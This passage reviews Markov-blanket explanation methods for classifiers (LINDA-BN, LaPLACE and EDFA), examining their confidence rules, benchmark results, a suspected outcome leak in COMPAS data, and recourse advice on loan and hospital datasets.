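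A learned blanket can predict well even when it is incomplete. With 200 features, ridge regression predicted better from HITON-MB's selections than from the full table in 58% of tasks, although the selections contained on average only 48.5% of the true blanket's members. In those tasks, removing many redundant columns helped ridge regression more than the missing members hurt it.

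## LINDA-BN: a Markov blanket for one prediction on diabetes and breast cancer data

LINDA-BN explains a single prediction by learning a Markov blanket from a perturbed sample instead of from a table of real patients. *An Interpretable Probabilistic Approach for Demystifying Black-box Predictive Models* (Moreira, Chou and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method, and *Decision Support Systems* published it in 2021 as *LINDA-BN*.

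LINDA-BN fits a Bayesian network to the classifier near one case, whereas LIME fits a linear formula. A Bayesian network is a graph in which each variable has a table of probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. The target variable is the classifier's output.

### How the method builds its graph

LINDA-BN assumes that all features run from 0 to 1. It generates 300 artificial cases by drawing each feature at random from within 0.1 of its value in the real case, and the classifier labels them. LINDA-BN then sorts the values of each feature into quartiles, four groups of equal size, and looks for the network that best fits the 300 rows.

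It searches by hill climbing, which means changing one arrow at a time and keeping the changes that improve a score. The score that Moreira and colleagues describe, called BIC, is

log-likelihood − ½ · ln(n) · (number of probabilities to estimate),

where n is the number of rows. The first term rewards a good fit and the second penalizes complicated graphs. With 300 rows, every additional probability costs 2.85. An arrow between a feature in quartiles and a yes-or-no output adds three probabilities, so it has to improve the fit by at least 8.6. This is impossible unless at least seven of the 300 artificial cases get a different label from the rest, and seven are enough only if they all fall in the same quartile.

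The user sees the whole network if it has at most ten variables, and otherwise only the Markov blanket of the output. The user therefore doesn't choose the number of features, but does choose the number of artificial cases and how far they may differ from the real one.

### Four rules for judging a prediction

Moreira and colleagues also want the graph to help readers decide whether to trust a prediction, and they propose four rules.

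| Rule | Pattern in the graph | Proposed reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Features point at the output, and the predicted class has a probability close to 1 | high confidence |
| 2 | No feature is connected to the output | unreliable and incorrect |
| 3 | The other class is more probable than the predicted one | close to the decision boundary, possibly wrong |
| 4 | The predicted class is the more probable one, but far from certain | uncertain |

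The decision boundary is where the classifier switches from one answer to the other. The probability in these rules is roughly the share of artificial cases that get a given label, so counting is enough to estimate it, without a graph. It measures how easily small changes in the features change the prediction. The rules use no information about whether the patient really has the disease.

Rule 3 requires a curved boundary, apart from sampling error. If the boundary is straight, reflecting any artificial case beyond it through the real case gives a point on the real case's side. At least half of the artificial cases should therefore get the same label as the real one.

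### An empty blanket is not a sign of error

Under Rule 2, an empty blanket is evidence that the classifier is wrong. Moreira and colleagues argue that it is unrealistic for the features to make no difference to the output. But the graph only describes the classifier's behavior close to the case, and the blanket is also empty when the classifier returns the same answer for all 300 artificial cases.

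Suppose a classifier predicts "diabetes" whenever a patient's glucose is above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows three patients who get this prediction.

| Patient's glucose | Range of artificial values | Share labelled "diabetes" | Blanket | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.80 to 1.00 | 100% | empty | 2: unreliable |
| 0.59 | 0.49 to 0.69 | 95% | glucose | 1: high confidence |
| 0.55 | 0.45 to 0.65 | 75% | glucose | 4: uncertain |

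Rule 2 rejects the prediction for the patient with the highest glucose, even though she is the furthest from the boundary. The flu classifier with a threshold of 0.5 returns "no" for everyone and is right for 90% of patients, but rule 2 would also reject all of its predictions.

A blanket can also be empty even when the output varies. Each feature's influence may be too weak for the search to detect in 300 rows, or two features may matter only in combination, so adding either arrow alone doesn't improve the score. Neither means that the prediction is wrong.

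Moreira and colleagues have little evidence for rule 2. When they let the features vary by up to 0.1, it never applied in either dataset. In the diabetes data, it applied only when the features could vary by more than 0.2, and they illustrate it with one wrong prediction at 0.25.

A follow-up by four of the same researchers contradicts rule 2. In *Through the looking glass*, Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2023) applied LINDA-BN to models simple enough to inspect directly. In some of the resulting networks, hardly any feature changed the probability of the output. This happened most often with the Iris, Mushroom and Nursery datasets, on which all the models had an accuracy of 1.00. Under rule 2, a network in which no feature changed that probability would mean an incorrect prediction. Velmurugan and colleagues instead conclude that the user "can have strong confidence" in a prediction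 that small changes don't affect, although this too only shows that the prediction is stable.

### Most of the errors came with high confidence

Moreira and colleagues trained one neural network to predict diabetes and another to diagnose breast cancer. The diabetes network was 73.8% accurate. The table shows how its predictions on the test set were distributed among the rules. A false positive is a healthy patient the network classified as diabetic, and a false negative is a diabetic patient it classified as healthy.

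| Rule | True positives | True negatives | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: high confidence | 76% | 96% | 57% | 86% |
| 3: contradiction | 18% | 0% | 14% | 0% |
| 4: uncertain | 6% | 4% | 29% | 14% |

Moreira and colleagues rightly conclude that correct predictions mostly fall under rule 1, the high-confidence rule. But they are wrong to conclude that rules 3 and 4 mostly coincide with misclassifications, since more than half of the false positives and nearly all of the false negatives also fell under rule 1.

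The percentages and the accuracy fit a test set of 80 patients, with 14 false positives and 7 false negatives. If that is right, the rules sorted the predictions as follows.

| Rule | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 1: high confidence | 50 | 14 |
| 3: contradiction | 6 | 2 |
| 4: uncertain | 3 | 5 |

The warnings do contain some information. Of the 16 predictions with a warning, 44% were wrong, compared with 22% of those without one. Error rates calculated from the training-set percentages are similar, at 40% and 21%. But two thirds of the errors in the test set came with no warning, so a doctor who relied on rule 1 would still be misled about one patient in five. Most of the warnings were for correct predictions.

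This is expected, because the rules measure only stability. If the network has learned something false about a group of patients, it will make the same mistake for a patient in the middle of that group and for all 300 slightly altered copies. The rules can therefore detect errors only near the decision boundary.

The breast cancer network was right 98.4% of the time, so the rules had few errors to detect. All its false positives fell under rule 1, in both the training set and the test set. The rules did better with false negatives in the training set, where five sixths fell under rule 3 or 4, but there may have been only six such patients. The test set had no false negatives. Moreira and colleagues write that all correct predictions in this dataset fell under rule 1, but in their table, 17% of the true negatives in the test set fall under rules 3 and 4.

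How confident the explanations are also depends on how much the features are allowed to vary. With very small variations, 92% of the diabetes predictions fell under rule 1. When Moreira and colleagues let the features vary by half of their range, almost 80% fell under rule 4. They chose a variation of 0.1 for the other experiments because it produced confident explanations and still flagged some possible errors.

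### From 30 features to six

The breast cancer data have 30 features, and Moreira and colleagues consider the full network too complicated to read. For one true positive, they show the network next to the Markov blanket, which contains six features. All six have edges pointing to the output, and the predicted class has a probability of about 1, so the prediction falls under rule 1. They suggest that a doctor could extend the graph beyond the blanket to study indirect influences.

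The short list is much easier to read, but it may not be a real blanket. If all the artificial cases got the same label, no feature can carry information about that label, and the blanket should be empty. If a few cases got a different label, 300 rows are still far too few to support six arrows, because six features in quartiles have 4,096 possible combinations. Under the BIC formula, the six arrows would add a penalty of about 11,700, while a perfect fit to a yes-or-no output could raise the score by no more than 208. The program therefore probably used another score, and some or all of the six features may be there by chance. The same doubt applies to other graphs in which features point at an almost constant output.

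### What the graph and the bar chart each show

For several diabetes patients, Moreira and colleagues show the LINDA-BN graph beside the bar charts of LIME and SHAP. For a correct, high-confidence prediction, the bar charts also emphasize features that count in favour of diabetes. In the examples for rules 3 and 4, they find it hard to tell from the bar charts that the prediction might be wrong. (The rule 4 example is a false positive in the text but a true positive in the caption.) The graph does better in this comparison only because it comes with a probability. A LIME chart could just as easily show the share of artificial cases with the same label.

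The graph can show more about how features work together than a bar chart, which gives one number per feature. The graph's probability tables, for instance, can represent explaining away. With the right software, a reader can also enter a value for one feature and see how the probability of the output changes.

However, the graph is not a causal diagram of diabetes, and its arrows between features are not evidence of how those features are related in real patients. LINDA-BN varies each feature independently, so any connection between glucose and insulin in the original data disappears from the artificial cases. For the same reason, the output should have only parents, and an arrow from the output to a feature is an artefact.

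A bar chart shows whether a feature counted for or against the prediction, and by how much. The arrows in the graph show neither, so a reader has to work out both from the probability tables. Bar charts can also explain very stable predictions. For the patient with a glucose of 0.90, LINDA-BN returns an empty blanket. But if half of all patients have a glucose above 0.5, SHAP compares the classifier's output of 1 for her with an average of 0.5 and attributes the whole difference to glucose.

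Velmurugan and colleagues tried to turn LINDA-BN's graphs into attributions. They measured how much the probability of the output changed when they entered each feature's value, and kept the features with scores in the top 5% of the range. They compared these features with those that a decision tree had used for the prediction.

| Data | Measure | LIME | SHAP | LINDA-BN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | selected features that the tree used | 89% | 100% | 49% |
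| Diabetes | features used by the tree that the method selected | 30% | 35% | 42% |
| Breast cancer | selected features that the tree used | 100% | 100% | 9% |
| Breast cancer | features used by the tree that the method selected | 43% | 43% | 43% |

LINDA-BN's rankings were almost unrelated to the true ones for every model in the study. But Velmurugan and colleagues selected features by score rather than by membership in the Markov blanket, so this test does not measure the quality of the blankets. When no feature affects the output, all the scores tie at zero and this procedure selects every feature, whereas the blanket is empty. They advise against using LINDA-BN for attributions and recommend exploring the network instead. They add that this requires some knowledge of statistics, which many doctors may not have.

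### Do people understand graphs better than bar charts?

Moreira and colleagues did not test readers, so their paper gives no evidence that people understand a Markov blanket better than a list of attributions. Other researchers have compared related kinds of explanation, with mixed results.

In the most relevant experiment, causal graphs did better than SHAP charts on one measure. Hoque and Mueller (2021), in *Outcome-Explorer*, asked 18 people without machine learning expertise to alter a model's prediction with as few changes as possible, such as lowering the predicted price of a house from $35,000 to $25,000. Each participant worked once with an interactive causal graph and once with SHAP charts, both based on the same model. Some changes had no effect. For example, once a user had set the property tax, changing its causes could no longer influence the predicted price through it.

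| Measure | Causal graph | SHAP charts |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to features that had no effect | 3.00 | 5.68 |
| All changes | 10.21 | 12.74 |
| Self-rated understanding, from 1 to 7 | 6.11 | 4.34 |

The difference in useless changes was statistically significant, which suggests that the graph helped people see when one feature made another redundant. With SHAP, participants kept changing features that the chart showed as having zero importance, partly because they suspected indirect effects. The difference in total changes was not significant, and neither the time taken nor trust improved. The graph also blurred arrows as soon as they stopped mattering, an advantage that a printed Markov blanket would lack.

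*Evaluating graph-based explanations for AI-based recommender systems* (2024) found no significant difference between graphs and SHAP on an objective test of how well people understood a recommender system. Participants who read a text explanation did better than those who saw a graph. Participants rated the SHAP version less usable than either the text or the graph.

Evidence on short lists of features is also divided. *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems* (2024) discusses an experiment by Hase and Bansal in which attribution charts helped participants predict what the model would do better than Anchors, a method that explains a prediction by a short if-then rule. But the participants were students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, and other studies found that such charts improved neither trust nor accuracy. Velmurugan and colleagues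 cite user studies in which rules were more helpful than attributions. An Anchors rule, like a Markov blanket, lists features without ranking them, but it also states the values that lead to the prediction, so these results may not apply to blankets.

Better evidence supports cutting a large graph down to its relevant part. *Less is more* (Kleinberg and Marsh, 2023) reports five experiments on decisions with causal diagrams. In the first, 263 people answered questions about managing body weight. One group saw a complex diagram, another saw only the part relevant to each question, and a third saw no diagram. Across the experiments, people made the best decisions with the simple diagrams, and adding even a little irrelevant information made their decisions worse. This supports hiding most of a large network, as LINDA-BN does. However, Kleinberg and Marsh tailored each diagram to the correct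 answer, whereas a Markov blanket contains everything that carries non-redundant information about the target, including features the reader can't change.

Even a simple diagram can make people's decisions worse when they already know the subject. In an experiment reported in *How causal information affects decisions*, 88.8% of participants answered an everyday question correctly without help, compared with 82.7% after reading a causal explanation and 80.1% after seeing a causal diagram. A doctor reading a Markov blanket for a diabetes prediction is also likely to have firm views about the disease, and might have similar trouble combining them with the graph.

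People's opinions of explanations are a poor substitute for such tests. Butz, Schulz and colleagues (2021), in *What is understandable in Bayesian network explanations?*, showed 20 people a Bayesian network about a homicide case and four other explanations derived from it. Eleven said the network gave them the most insight, but questions about what the arrows meant and where the pictures came from came up seven times. The survey recorded only whether participants thought they understood the explanations. In *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Explainability for Multivariate Time Series* (2021), participants likewise judged whether attributions had helped them understand a prediction. They said yes in 86 of 200 cases with LIME and 82 of 200 with SHAP, compared with 7 of 200 without an explanation.

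## LaPLACE: Markov blankets against the top five features of LIME and SHAP

LaPLACE, like LINDA-BN, explains a prediction by looking for the Markov blanket of a classifier's output in a perturbed sample. Minn (2023) introduced the method and compared it with the top five features by attribution from LIME and from SHAP. Minn's central claim is that the blanket determines the number of features, so the user no longer has to choose it.

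### How LaPLACE builds an explanation

Given a classifier and a case, LaPLACE works in five steps.

1. It counts how often each value of each feature occurs in the training data, after sorting continuous features into 20 bins.
2. It generates a perturbed sample by drawing random values that follow those frequencies. Minn used 5,000 artificial cases.
3. The classifier labels every artificial case.
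4. The algorithm IPC-MB searches the labelled cases for the blanket.
5. A second program draws arrows between the features in the blanket and the output, and estimates the probabilities by counting.

The user receives a list of features, a graph and its probability tables. In the flu example, one table entry would be the share of artificial patients with sneezing and no hay fever whom the classifier labels "flu". Minn interprets the graph as showing causes and effects, although when the inputs vary independently, the output can have parents but no children in the graph.

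LaPLACE's second step seems to lose the focus on a single case. LINDA-BN keeps every artificial value within 0.1 of the real one, and LIME gives distant cases less weight. LaPLACE takes the case as an input, but Minn describes no limit on how far the artificial values may stray from it and no weighting by distance. If the artificial values don't depend on the case, the Markov blankets for different cases will differ only because of sampling error.

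Suppose a classifier uses only glucose for patients under 40 and only body mass index for older ones. Artificial cases close to a 25-year-old patient would show that only glucose matters for her, whereas artificial cases from the whole range would put age, glucose and body mass index in every patient's blanket. One advantage of the wider range is that LaPLACE would list glucose for the patient far above the glucose threshold, for whom LINDA-BN returned an empty blanket.

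Drawing each feature separately also creates impossible cases. The criminal records in Minn's experiment, for example, seem to contain both age and age group, so LaPLACE could generate a 20-year-old defendant in the group "Greater than 45". Marginal Shapley values have the same problem, which Cinquini and Guidotti (2022) address by generating the artificial cases from known causal relations.

For the same reason, LaPLACE may not remove redundant features. If a table lists the number of earlier offences in two columns, a classifier built from many decision trees will probably use both. The columns vary independently in the perturbed sample, so both belong to the blanket of the output, although the second adds no information about any real defendant. The guarantee that the blanket has no redundant members holds only for the perturbed sample.

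### Sample size takes the place of N

LaPLACE users don't set N, but the length of the list still depends on two settings, the significance level of the independence tests and the number of artificial cases. Minn gives 0.001 as an example of the significance level, much stricter than the usual 0.05.

Suppose a feature is present in half of the artificial cases, and the classifier returns "yes" about half the time. With 5,000 cases and a significance level of 0.001, the chi-square test finds a connection if the share of "yes" answers differs by more than about 4.7 percentage points between cases with and without the feature. This threshold changes with the settings.

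| Artificial cases | Level 0.05 | Level 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8.8 points | 14.7 points |
| 5,000 | 2.8 points | 4.7 points |
| 50,000 | 0.9 points | 1.5 points |

Many trained classifiers respond slightly to nearly every feature, so the true Markov blanket of their output contains nearly every feature. LaPLACE's list would grow towards that blanket as the user generated more cases. A short list therefore means that few features have an influence large enough for the test to detect. This cutoff is more principled than N = 5 because it corresponds to a strength of influence, but the user still controls it through the number of cases. The cutoff is also higher for continuous features. With a yes-or-no output, a feature split into 20 bins needs a test statistic of 43.8 to pass, compared with 10.8 for a yes-or-no feature.

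### The comparison

Minn used two datasets. The first consists of 10,000 records that Minn generated from ALARM, a Bayesian network that represents the monitoring of patients in intensive care. The target, which has three possible values, was whether a patient's breathing tube is in the right place, and the other 36 variables were the features. The second dataset, COMPAS, describes criminal defendants scored by a commercial program of the same name, which predicts whether they will reoffend. The target was reoffending, and there were 27 features. Minn explained the predictions of Minn's own random forest, a combination of many decision trees, so the explanations are not about the COMPAS program.

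For each explanation, Minn gave three kinds of classifier only the features that the explanation listed, and tested their predictions on 20% of the dataset. The table shows the average F1 score over 100 explanations. F1 combines the share of the classifier's predictions of a class that are correct with the share of the class's actual members that it finds. A perfect score is 1.

| Data | Explainer | Features | Random forest | Bayesian network | Support vector machine |
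|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALARM | LIME | 5 | 0.945 | 0.921 | 0.933 |
| ALARM | SHAP | 5 | 0.959 | 0.951 | 0.957 |
| ALARM | LaPLACE | 5.79 on average | 0.981 | 0.965 | 0.973 |
| COMPAS | LIME | 5 | 0.953 | 0.952 | 0.952 |
| COMPAS | SHAP | 5 | 0.932 | 0.932 | 0.932 |
| COMPAS | LaPLACE | 4.70 on average | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

LaPLACE did best in every column. On ALARM, however, it used 16% more features than LIME and SHAP. Minn tested those two with only one value of N and did not try N = 6, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference comes from choosing better features and how much from choosing more.

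ALARM has a known causal graph, so Minn could also have checked which features LaPLACE found. According to the arrows in R Documentation's *ALARM monitoring system (synthetic) data set*, the outcome, the position of the tube, has no parents, five children and three spouses that aren't also its children. Its blanket therefore has eight members, too many for a list of five. LaPLACE's lists were also too short, averaging fewer than six features. This need not be an error, because LaPLACE looks for the blanket of the forest's output, and the forest may have ignored some of the eight. But Minn doesn't report how many of the eight were in the lists.

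The code is on GitHub, but nobody appears to have published a replication, and Minn has apparently not published a revised version of the paper.

### A list can predict the outcome without explaining the model

Minn calls these F1 scores "local accuracy", but they don't measure what the paper defines by that name, which is whether an explanation's own simple model returns the same answer as the classifier for the case. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024) uses a similar idea. It defines a local explanation as a region around the case together with a simple classifier for that region. One could test such an explanation by counting how often the simple classifier and the original one agree within the region.

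In the experiment, Minn instead trained new classifiers on the listed features and compared their predictions with the outcome over the whole dataset. This comparison does not use the random forest that the lists were supposed to explain.

The two measures can rank the same lists differently. The hospital model predicts the first disease in Ma and Tourani's network from the second disease, S, alone, so a list containing only S is faithful to the model. A test like Minn's would score a list of the risk factors A, B and C higher, although the model ignores all three.

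The ALARM scores are still evidence that LaPLACE selects useful features. If the random forest is accurate, the features it relies on should contain much of the table's information about the outcome, and the F1 scores suggest that the features LaPLACE selects contain more of that information than the top five from LIME and SHAP.

### Why the score on COMPAS is perfect

No realistic model predicts perfectly who will reoffend. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how the news organisation collected its data and tested the COMPAS program. If a medium or high score counts as a prediction of reoffending, COMPAS was right about 4,716 of 7,214 defendants, or 65%. Barenstein's *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the data wrongly include 998 reoffenders whom ProPublica had followed for less than two years, but that this mistake has little effect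 on COMPAS's overall accuracy.

A score of 1.000 therefore suggests that one or more of the features recorded the outcome. Minn's dataset has 18,316 rows, as does a table with a very similar name in Baselight's *COMPAS Recidivism Racial Bias*. That table includes the seriousness of the original charge and of any new charge. Hugging Face has a copy of a table with the same columns, and in its first 60 rows, two columns determine the target without error.

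| Original charge | New charge | Target |
|---|---|---|
| recorded | recorded | 1 (reoffended) |
| recorded | empty | 0 (did not reoffend) |
| empty | empty | −1 |

The third value probably marks people whose COMPAS scores ProPublica could not match to a criminal case. ProPublica removed these people from its analysis, but Minn kept three values of the target.

Minn does not list the 27 features. The table has 40 columns, and Minn removed those related to identity, dates and case numbers. Removing four columns that identify the person, seven dates, the target and one column that appears to be empty leaves exactly 27, including the new charge. But Minn says every feature has between 2 and 20 distinct values, and the columns that describe the charges in words have hundreds, so Minn may have grouped these values or chosen a slightly different set of columns.

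Some defendants also appear in more than one row. ProPublica's data cover 11,757 people at the pretrial stage, so at least 6,559 of the 18,316 rows must be repeat entries for the same people. On Hugging Face, one defendant appears in six consecutive rows that differ only in their ID number. If Minn split the rows at random, many defendants in the test set were also in the training set. Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) found this problem in *TabReD* in a benchmark dataset called "compass", which OpenML's *compass* (2022) traces to a closely related ProPublica file. But repeated rows alone are unlikely to produce a perfect score, because they don't help a classifier predict outcomes for defendants who appear only once.

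A routine check could have caught the problem. *PaMIR* (2026), a collection of loan-default datasets, automatically tests whether any single numeric column nearly separates the two outcomes and whether missing values reveal the outcome. The empty cells for the new charge would fail the second test.

The comparison still has some value despite the leak, because all three methods explained a classifier with access to the same columns. Only LaPLACE's lists always contained enough of those columns for a perfect prediction. An analyst who saw the new charge on one of these lists would know that something was wrong with the data.

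The leak may also explain SHAP's score of 0.932 with all three classifiers. Several columns describe the new offence. If they filled most of a top-five list, the list would identify every reoffender but might not separate the other two groups. Such a list would score about 0.93 if the third group made up 5% of the rows. Redundant features would then have taken the place of a necessary one, but Minn doesn't report which features the lists contained.

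LIME's scores also varied a lot around their average. Its random forest scores on COMPAS had a standard deviation of 0.094. That would happen if 80 of the 100 lists scored 1.000 and the other 20 scored 0.765, so LIME may have found a perfect set for most cases.

### The same five features every time

Minn's second measure is consistency. Minn pooled the lists from all explanations and calculated the entropy of the result:

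H = −Σ pᵢ · log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of all entries in the pooled lists that name feature i. Minn doesn't state the base of the logarithm, but it has to be 2. With natural logarithms, 27 features could not produce an entropy above 3.30, and LIME and SHAP both exceed that on COMPAS.

Raising 2 to the power of the entropy makes the scores easier to read. The result is the number of features that would give the same entropy if all of them appeared equally often.

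| Data | Explainer | Entropy | Equivalent number of features | Average length of list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALARM | LIME | 3.78 | 13.7 | 5 |
| ALARM | SHAP | 4.23 | 18.8 | 5 |
| ALARM | LaPLACE | 2.72 | 6.6 | 5.79 |
| COMPAS | LIME | 3.79 | 13.8 | 5 |
| COMPAS | SHAP | 3.93 | 15.2 | 5 |
| COMPAS | LaPLACE | 2.31 | 5.0 | 4.70 |

On COMPAS, LaPLACE's average list length of 4.70 and entropy of 2.31 almost completely determine what its lists looked like. Lists have these values if four features appear in every list and a fifth appears in 70% of them, and no other pattern with this average length has a lower entropy. A single appearance of a sixth feature in 100 lists would have raised the entropy to 2.33. LaPLACE therefore gave practically the same explanation for every defendant, sometimes dropping one feature.

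The fifth feature was also unnecessary for predicting the outcome. The F1 score was 1.000 with a standard deviation of 0.000, so the 30 or so lists without that feature must have predicted as well as the others.

Minn takes the low entropy as evidence that LaPLACE is more faithful and useful, but entropy measures only agreement between lists. An explainer that named age for every case and every classifier would get a perfect score of 0. The measure also favours short lists. A method that always returns five features cannot score below 2.32, so LIME and SHAP could not have matched LaPLACE on COMPAS even if their lists had been identical.

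If the 100 explanations were for different cases, a local method should produce some lists that differ. The classifier that uses glucose for younger patients and body mass index for older ones needs two different explanations. LaPLACE's uniform lists look more like a description of the whole classifier, as expected if its artificial cases come from the whole range of the data. Such a description can be useful, but a defendant who asks why the classifier put him in the high-risk group would get the same list of features as a defendant in the low-risk group. Only the probabilities in the Bayesian network could distinguish the two cases, and Minn didn't test those.

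Some of the disagreement between LIME's lists is probably noise. *Explaining black boxes with a SMILE* (2023) notes that LIME can give inconsistent results across repeated explanations because it generates artificial cases at random, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) found SHAP more stable. In Minn's experiment, though, SHAP's lists varied more than LIME's on both datasets. Minn would have had to explain each case several times to separate noise from real differences between cases.

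The uniform lists also weaken the argument against a fixed N. Minn argues that the right number of features varies between datasets and that LaPLACE adapts to it. LaPLACE did return longer lists on ALARM than on COMPAS. But every COMPAS list had four or five features, so someone who chose one N for that dataset would have lost very little flexibility.

### Would the blanket reveal discrimination?

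Minn also argues that LaPLACE can expose unfair classifiers because its explanations show when a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, affects a prediction directly or indirectly. The paper reports no results on either attribute, and Minn acknowledges in the conclusion not having assessed fairness.

The argument works when the classifier uses race directly. If the random forest's output depends strongly enough on the race column, race belongs to the output's Markov blanket and LaPLACE should list it. A top-five explanation could miss race if it had the sixth-largest attribution.

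The Markov blanket doesn't reveal indirect influence. If a program predicts reoffending only from the number of earlier arrests, race is outside the blanket even if police arrest Black people more often for the same behaviour. This is true whether the analyst uses real or artificial defendants. Minn suggests that a sensitive attribute might appear as a spouse of the output, but the output has no spouses.

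A blanket can also contain race when the program doesn't use race, if the table lacks some of the program's inputs. ProPublica found that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high COMPAS score, after accounting for age, gender, earlier offences, the type of charge and later reoffending. In a table with only those columns, race would belong to the blanket of the score. But Barenstein notes that the COMPAS survey has over 130 questions, and race could be a proxy for answers that ProPublica's table doesn't record.

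ProPublica's best-known finding is that, among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had given a medium or high score to 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants. ProPublica did not need an explanation of the program to find this. An auditor can make the same comparison for any classifier by counting its errors in each group, whether or not race is in the Markov blanket.

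## Loan and hospital data: using the blanket to tell people what would change a decision

A rejected loan applicant usually wants to know what they could change to get approved. Researchers call advice about such changes algorithmic recourse. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give rejected applicants the "principal reasons" for the decision. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, report that lenders typically give a top-N explanation, which lists the features with the largest scores from methods such as SHAP and LIME.

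In *Explanations-Driven Active Feature Acquisition for Algorithmic Recourse*, Galwaduge and Samarabandu (2026) use the Markov blanket of the outcome instead. Their method, EDFA, also selects which facts a lender or hospital should ask for next, since collecting each one takes time or money.

### Sorting the features

EDFA learns the blanket from training data and then divides the features into three groups for each person.

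| Group | Features in it |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual | known blanket members that would flip the prediction if their value changed |
| Semifactual | blanket members that are still unknown, or that would not flip the prediction at present |
| Alterfactual | all features outside the blanket |

EDFA decides whether a known blanket member is counterfactual by replacing its value, keeping the other features fixed, and running the model again. The share of replacements that flip the prediction measures the feature's necessity. This measure comes from *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal and Tan, 2020). A semifactual feature can become counterfactual as the lender learns more about the applicant.

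### When a change of bank starts to matter

Galwaduge and Samarabandu prove that a spouse becomes informative only once the shared child is known. Suppose the outcome is whether an applicant is in financial difficulty, as 20% are, and that 20% have recently changed banks, independently of their finances. Financial difficulty can lead to a missed payment, and so can changing banks, because automatic payments may fail afterwards. The probability of a missed payment is 0.8 for applicants with both, 0.6 for those with exactly one, and 0.05 for those with neither. The table shows the probability of financial difficulty.

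| What the lender knows about payments | Applicant changed banks | Applicant did not |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 20% | 20% |
| missed a payment | 25% | 75% |
| missed no payment | 11% | 10% |

Suppose the lender rejects anyone with a probability above 30%. Before it knows about payments, it accepts all applicants, whether or not they changed banks. After it learns of a missed payment, it rejects an applicant who stayed with the same bank but accepts one who switched, because the switch explains away the missed payment. The change of bank has therefore moved from the semifactual to the counterfactual group.

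The proof requires that the spouse is connected to the outcome only through their shared child, and that the lender knows neither the child nor any of its effects. For example, a late fee on the applicant's statement would already make the change of bank informative. Even when the lender knows the child, the spouse may not change the decision, because the lender accepts an applicant who missed no payments whether or not they changed banks.

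This information would help an applicant who switched banks and forgot to mention it, but it would be bad advice for anyone else, since switching banks now can't explain a payment missed last month.

### Choosing what to ask next

EDFA groups each parent or child of the outcome with the spouses that belong to it. It scores a group by

(number of spouses + 1) / (cost of learning the parent or child),

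and starts with the highest score. Suppose a payment record costs 5 and has one spouse, the change of bank, while proof of income costs 2 and has none. The scores are 2/5 = 0.4 and 1/2 = 0.5, so EDFA asks for proof of income first. It then asks for the payment record, and only after that about the change of bank. If a group has several spouses, EDFA picks the one that provides the most information about the outcome per unit of cost.

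The score is biased upward because it counts spouses even if they could not flip the prediction. The exact order of blanket members seems to matter little. Results changed little when Galwaduge and Samarabandu removed the rule that puts parents and children before spouses, or when, in another test, they ranked spouses by cost alone. Picking blanket members at random did worse at some stages on two credit datasets, but about as well on hospital data.

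### The experiment on seven datasets

Galwaduge and Samarabandu compared EDFA with DIME, EDDI and GSMRL, three methods that choose features to improve the prediction. Two of the datasets are about income, four are about credit, and Diabetes 130 is about whether diabetic patients return to hospital. The table shows the average number of features EDFA acquired and the range of averages for the other three methods.

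| Dataset | Acquired by EDFA | Acquired by the others | Size of the blanket | All features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 3 | 7.6–8 | 6 | 13 |
| German Credit | 2 | 15.1–15.9 | 2 | 20 |
| HELOC | 4 | 17.6–18 | 5 | 22 |
| Taiwan Credit | 7 | 16.2–18 | 7 | 23 |
| ACS Income | 5 | 7 | 5 | 10 |
| GMSC | 2 | 6.3–7 | 3 | 10 |
| Diabetes 130 | 10 | 29–29.6 | 11 | 39 |

EDFA acquired fewer features than DIME because it acquires only features in the blanket. It skipped few of those. In six of the seven datasets, it acquired every blanket member or all but one. For one diabetes patient, both methods acquired ten blanket members, but DIME also acquired 19 features outside the blanket.

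EDFA's predictions were about as accurate as those of DIME and GSMRL, and usually more accurate than EDDI's, so the extra features did little to improve accuracy.

The next table compares the advice. Distance is how far the suggested values are from the person's real ones, with each feature scaled by its range.

| Dataset | Features to change, EDFA | Features to change, others | Distance, EDFA | Distance, others |
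|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 1.58 | 2.41–2.43 | 0.191 | 0.238–0.245 |
| German Credit | 1.10 | 2.08–2.12 | 0.379 | 0.242–0.254 |
| HELOC | 1.57 | 2.08–2.09 | 0.112 | 0.164–0.169 |
| Taiwan Credit | 1.25 | 2.16–2.19 | 0.168 | 0.142–0.165 |
| ACS Income | 1.52 | 2.06–2.10 | 0.178 | 0.150–0.151 |
| Diabetes 130 | 1.45 | 1.95–2.01 | 0.162 | 0.179–0.186 |

EDFA's advice always involved fewer changes, but this too is partly because it had fewer features to change. The blanket for German Credit has two features, so the advice can't involve more than two changes. The total distance was smaller on only three of the six datasets. It was about 50% larger on German Credit, where an applicant would have to make one large change instead of two small ones.

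GMSC is missing from the table because EDFA found too little recourse to average. Galwaduge and Samarabandu conclude that no features in its blanket flip the prediction. But Cheon and colleagues used data from the same Kaggle competition and found that 76% of the applicants rejected by an XGBoost model could get approval by changing a single feature. The two studies prepared the data differently and trained separate models, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, by searching only the blanket, EDFA may have missed changes that many applicants could have used to get approval.

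Some of EDFA's advice is also impossible to follow. For one person in the Taiwan data, the prediction would flip if an earlier late payment had been on time. For a diabetes patient, EDFA suggested seven more medications and changing insulin from "no" to "down", although a patient who takes no insulin can't reduce the dose. EDFA treats every blanket member except sensitive features, such as age and race, as something a person can change.

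### When the model uses features outside the blanket

The proofs assume that the model uses only the features in the outcome's Markov blanket, which Galwaduge and Samarabandu call the aligned-model assumption. Under this assumption, changing any other feature cannot affect the prediction. Without it, the alterfactual group may contain features that would flip the prediction.

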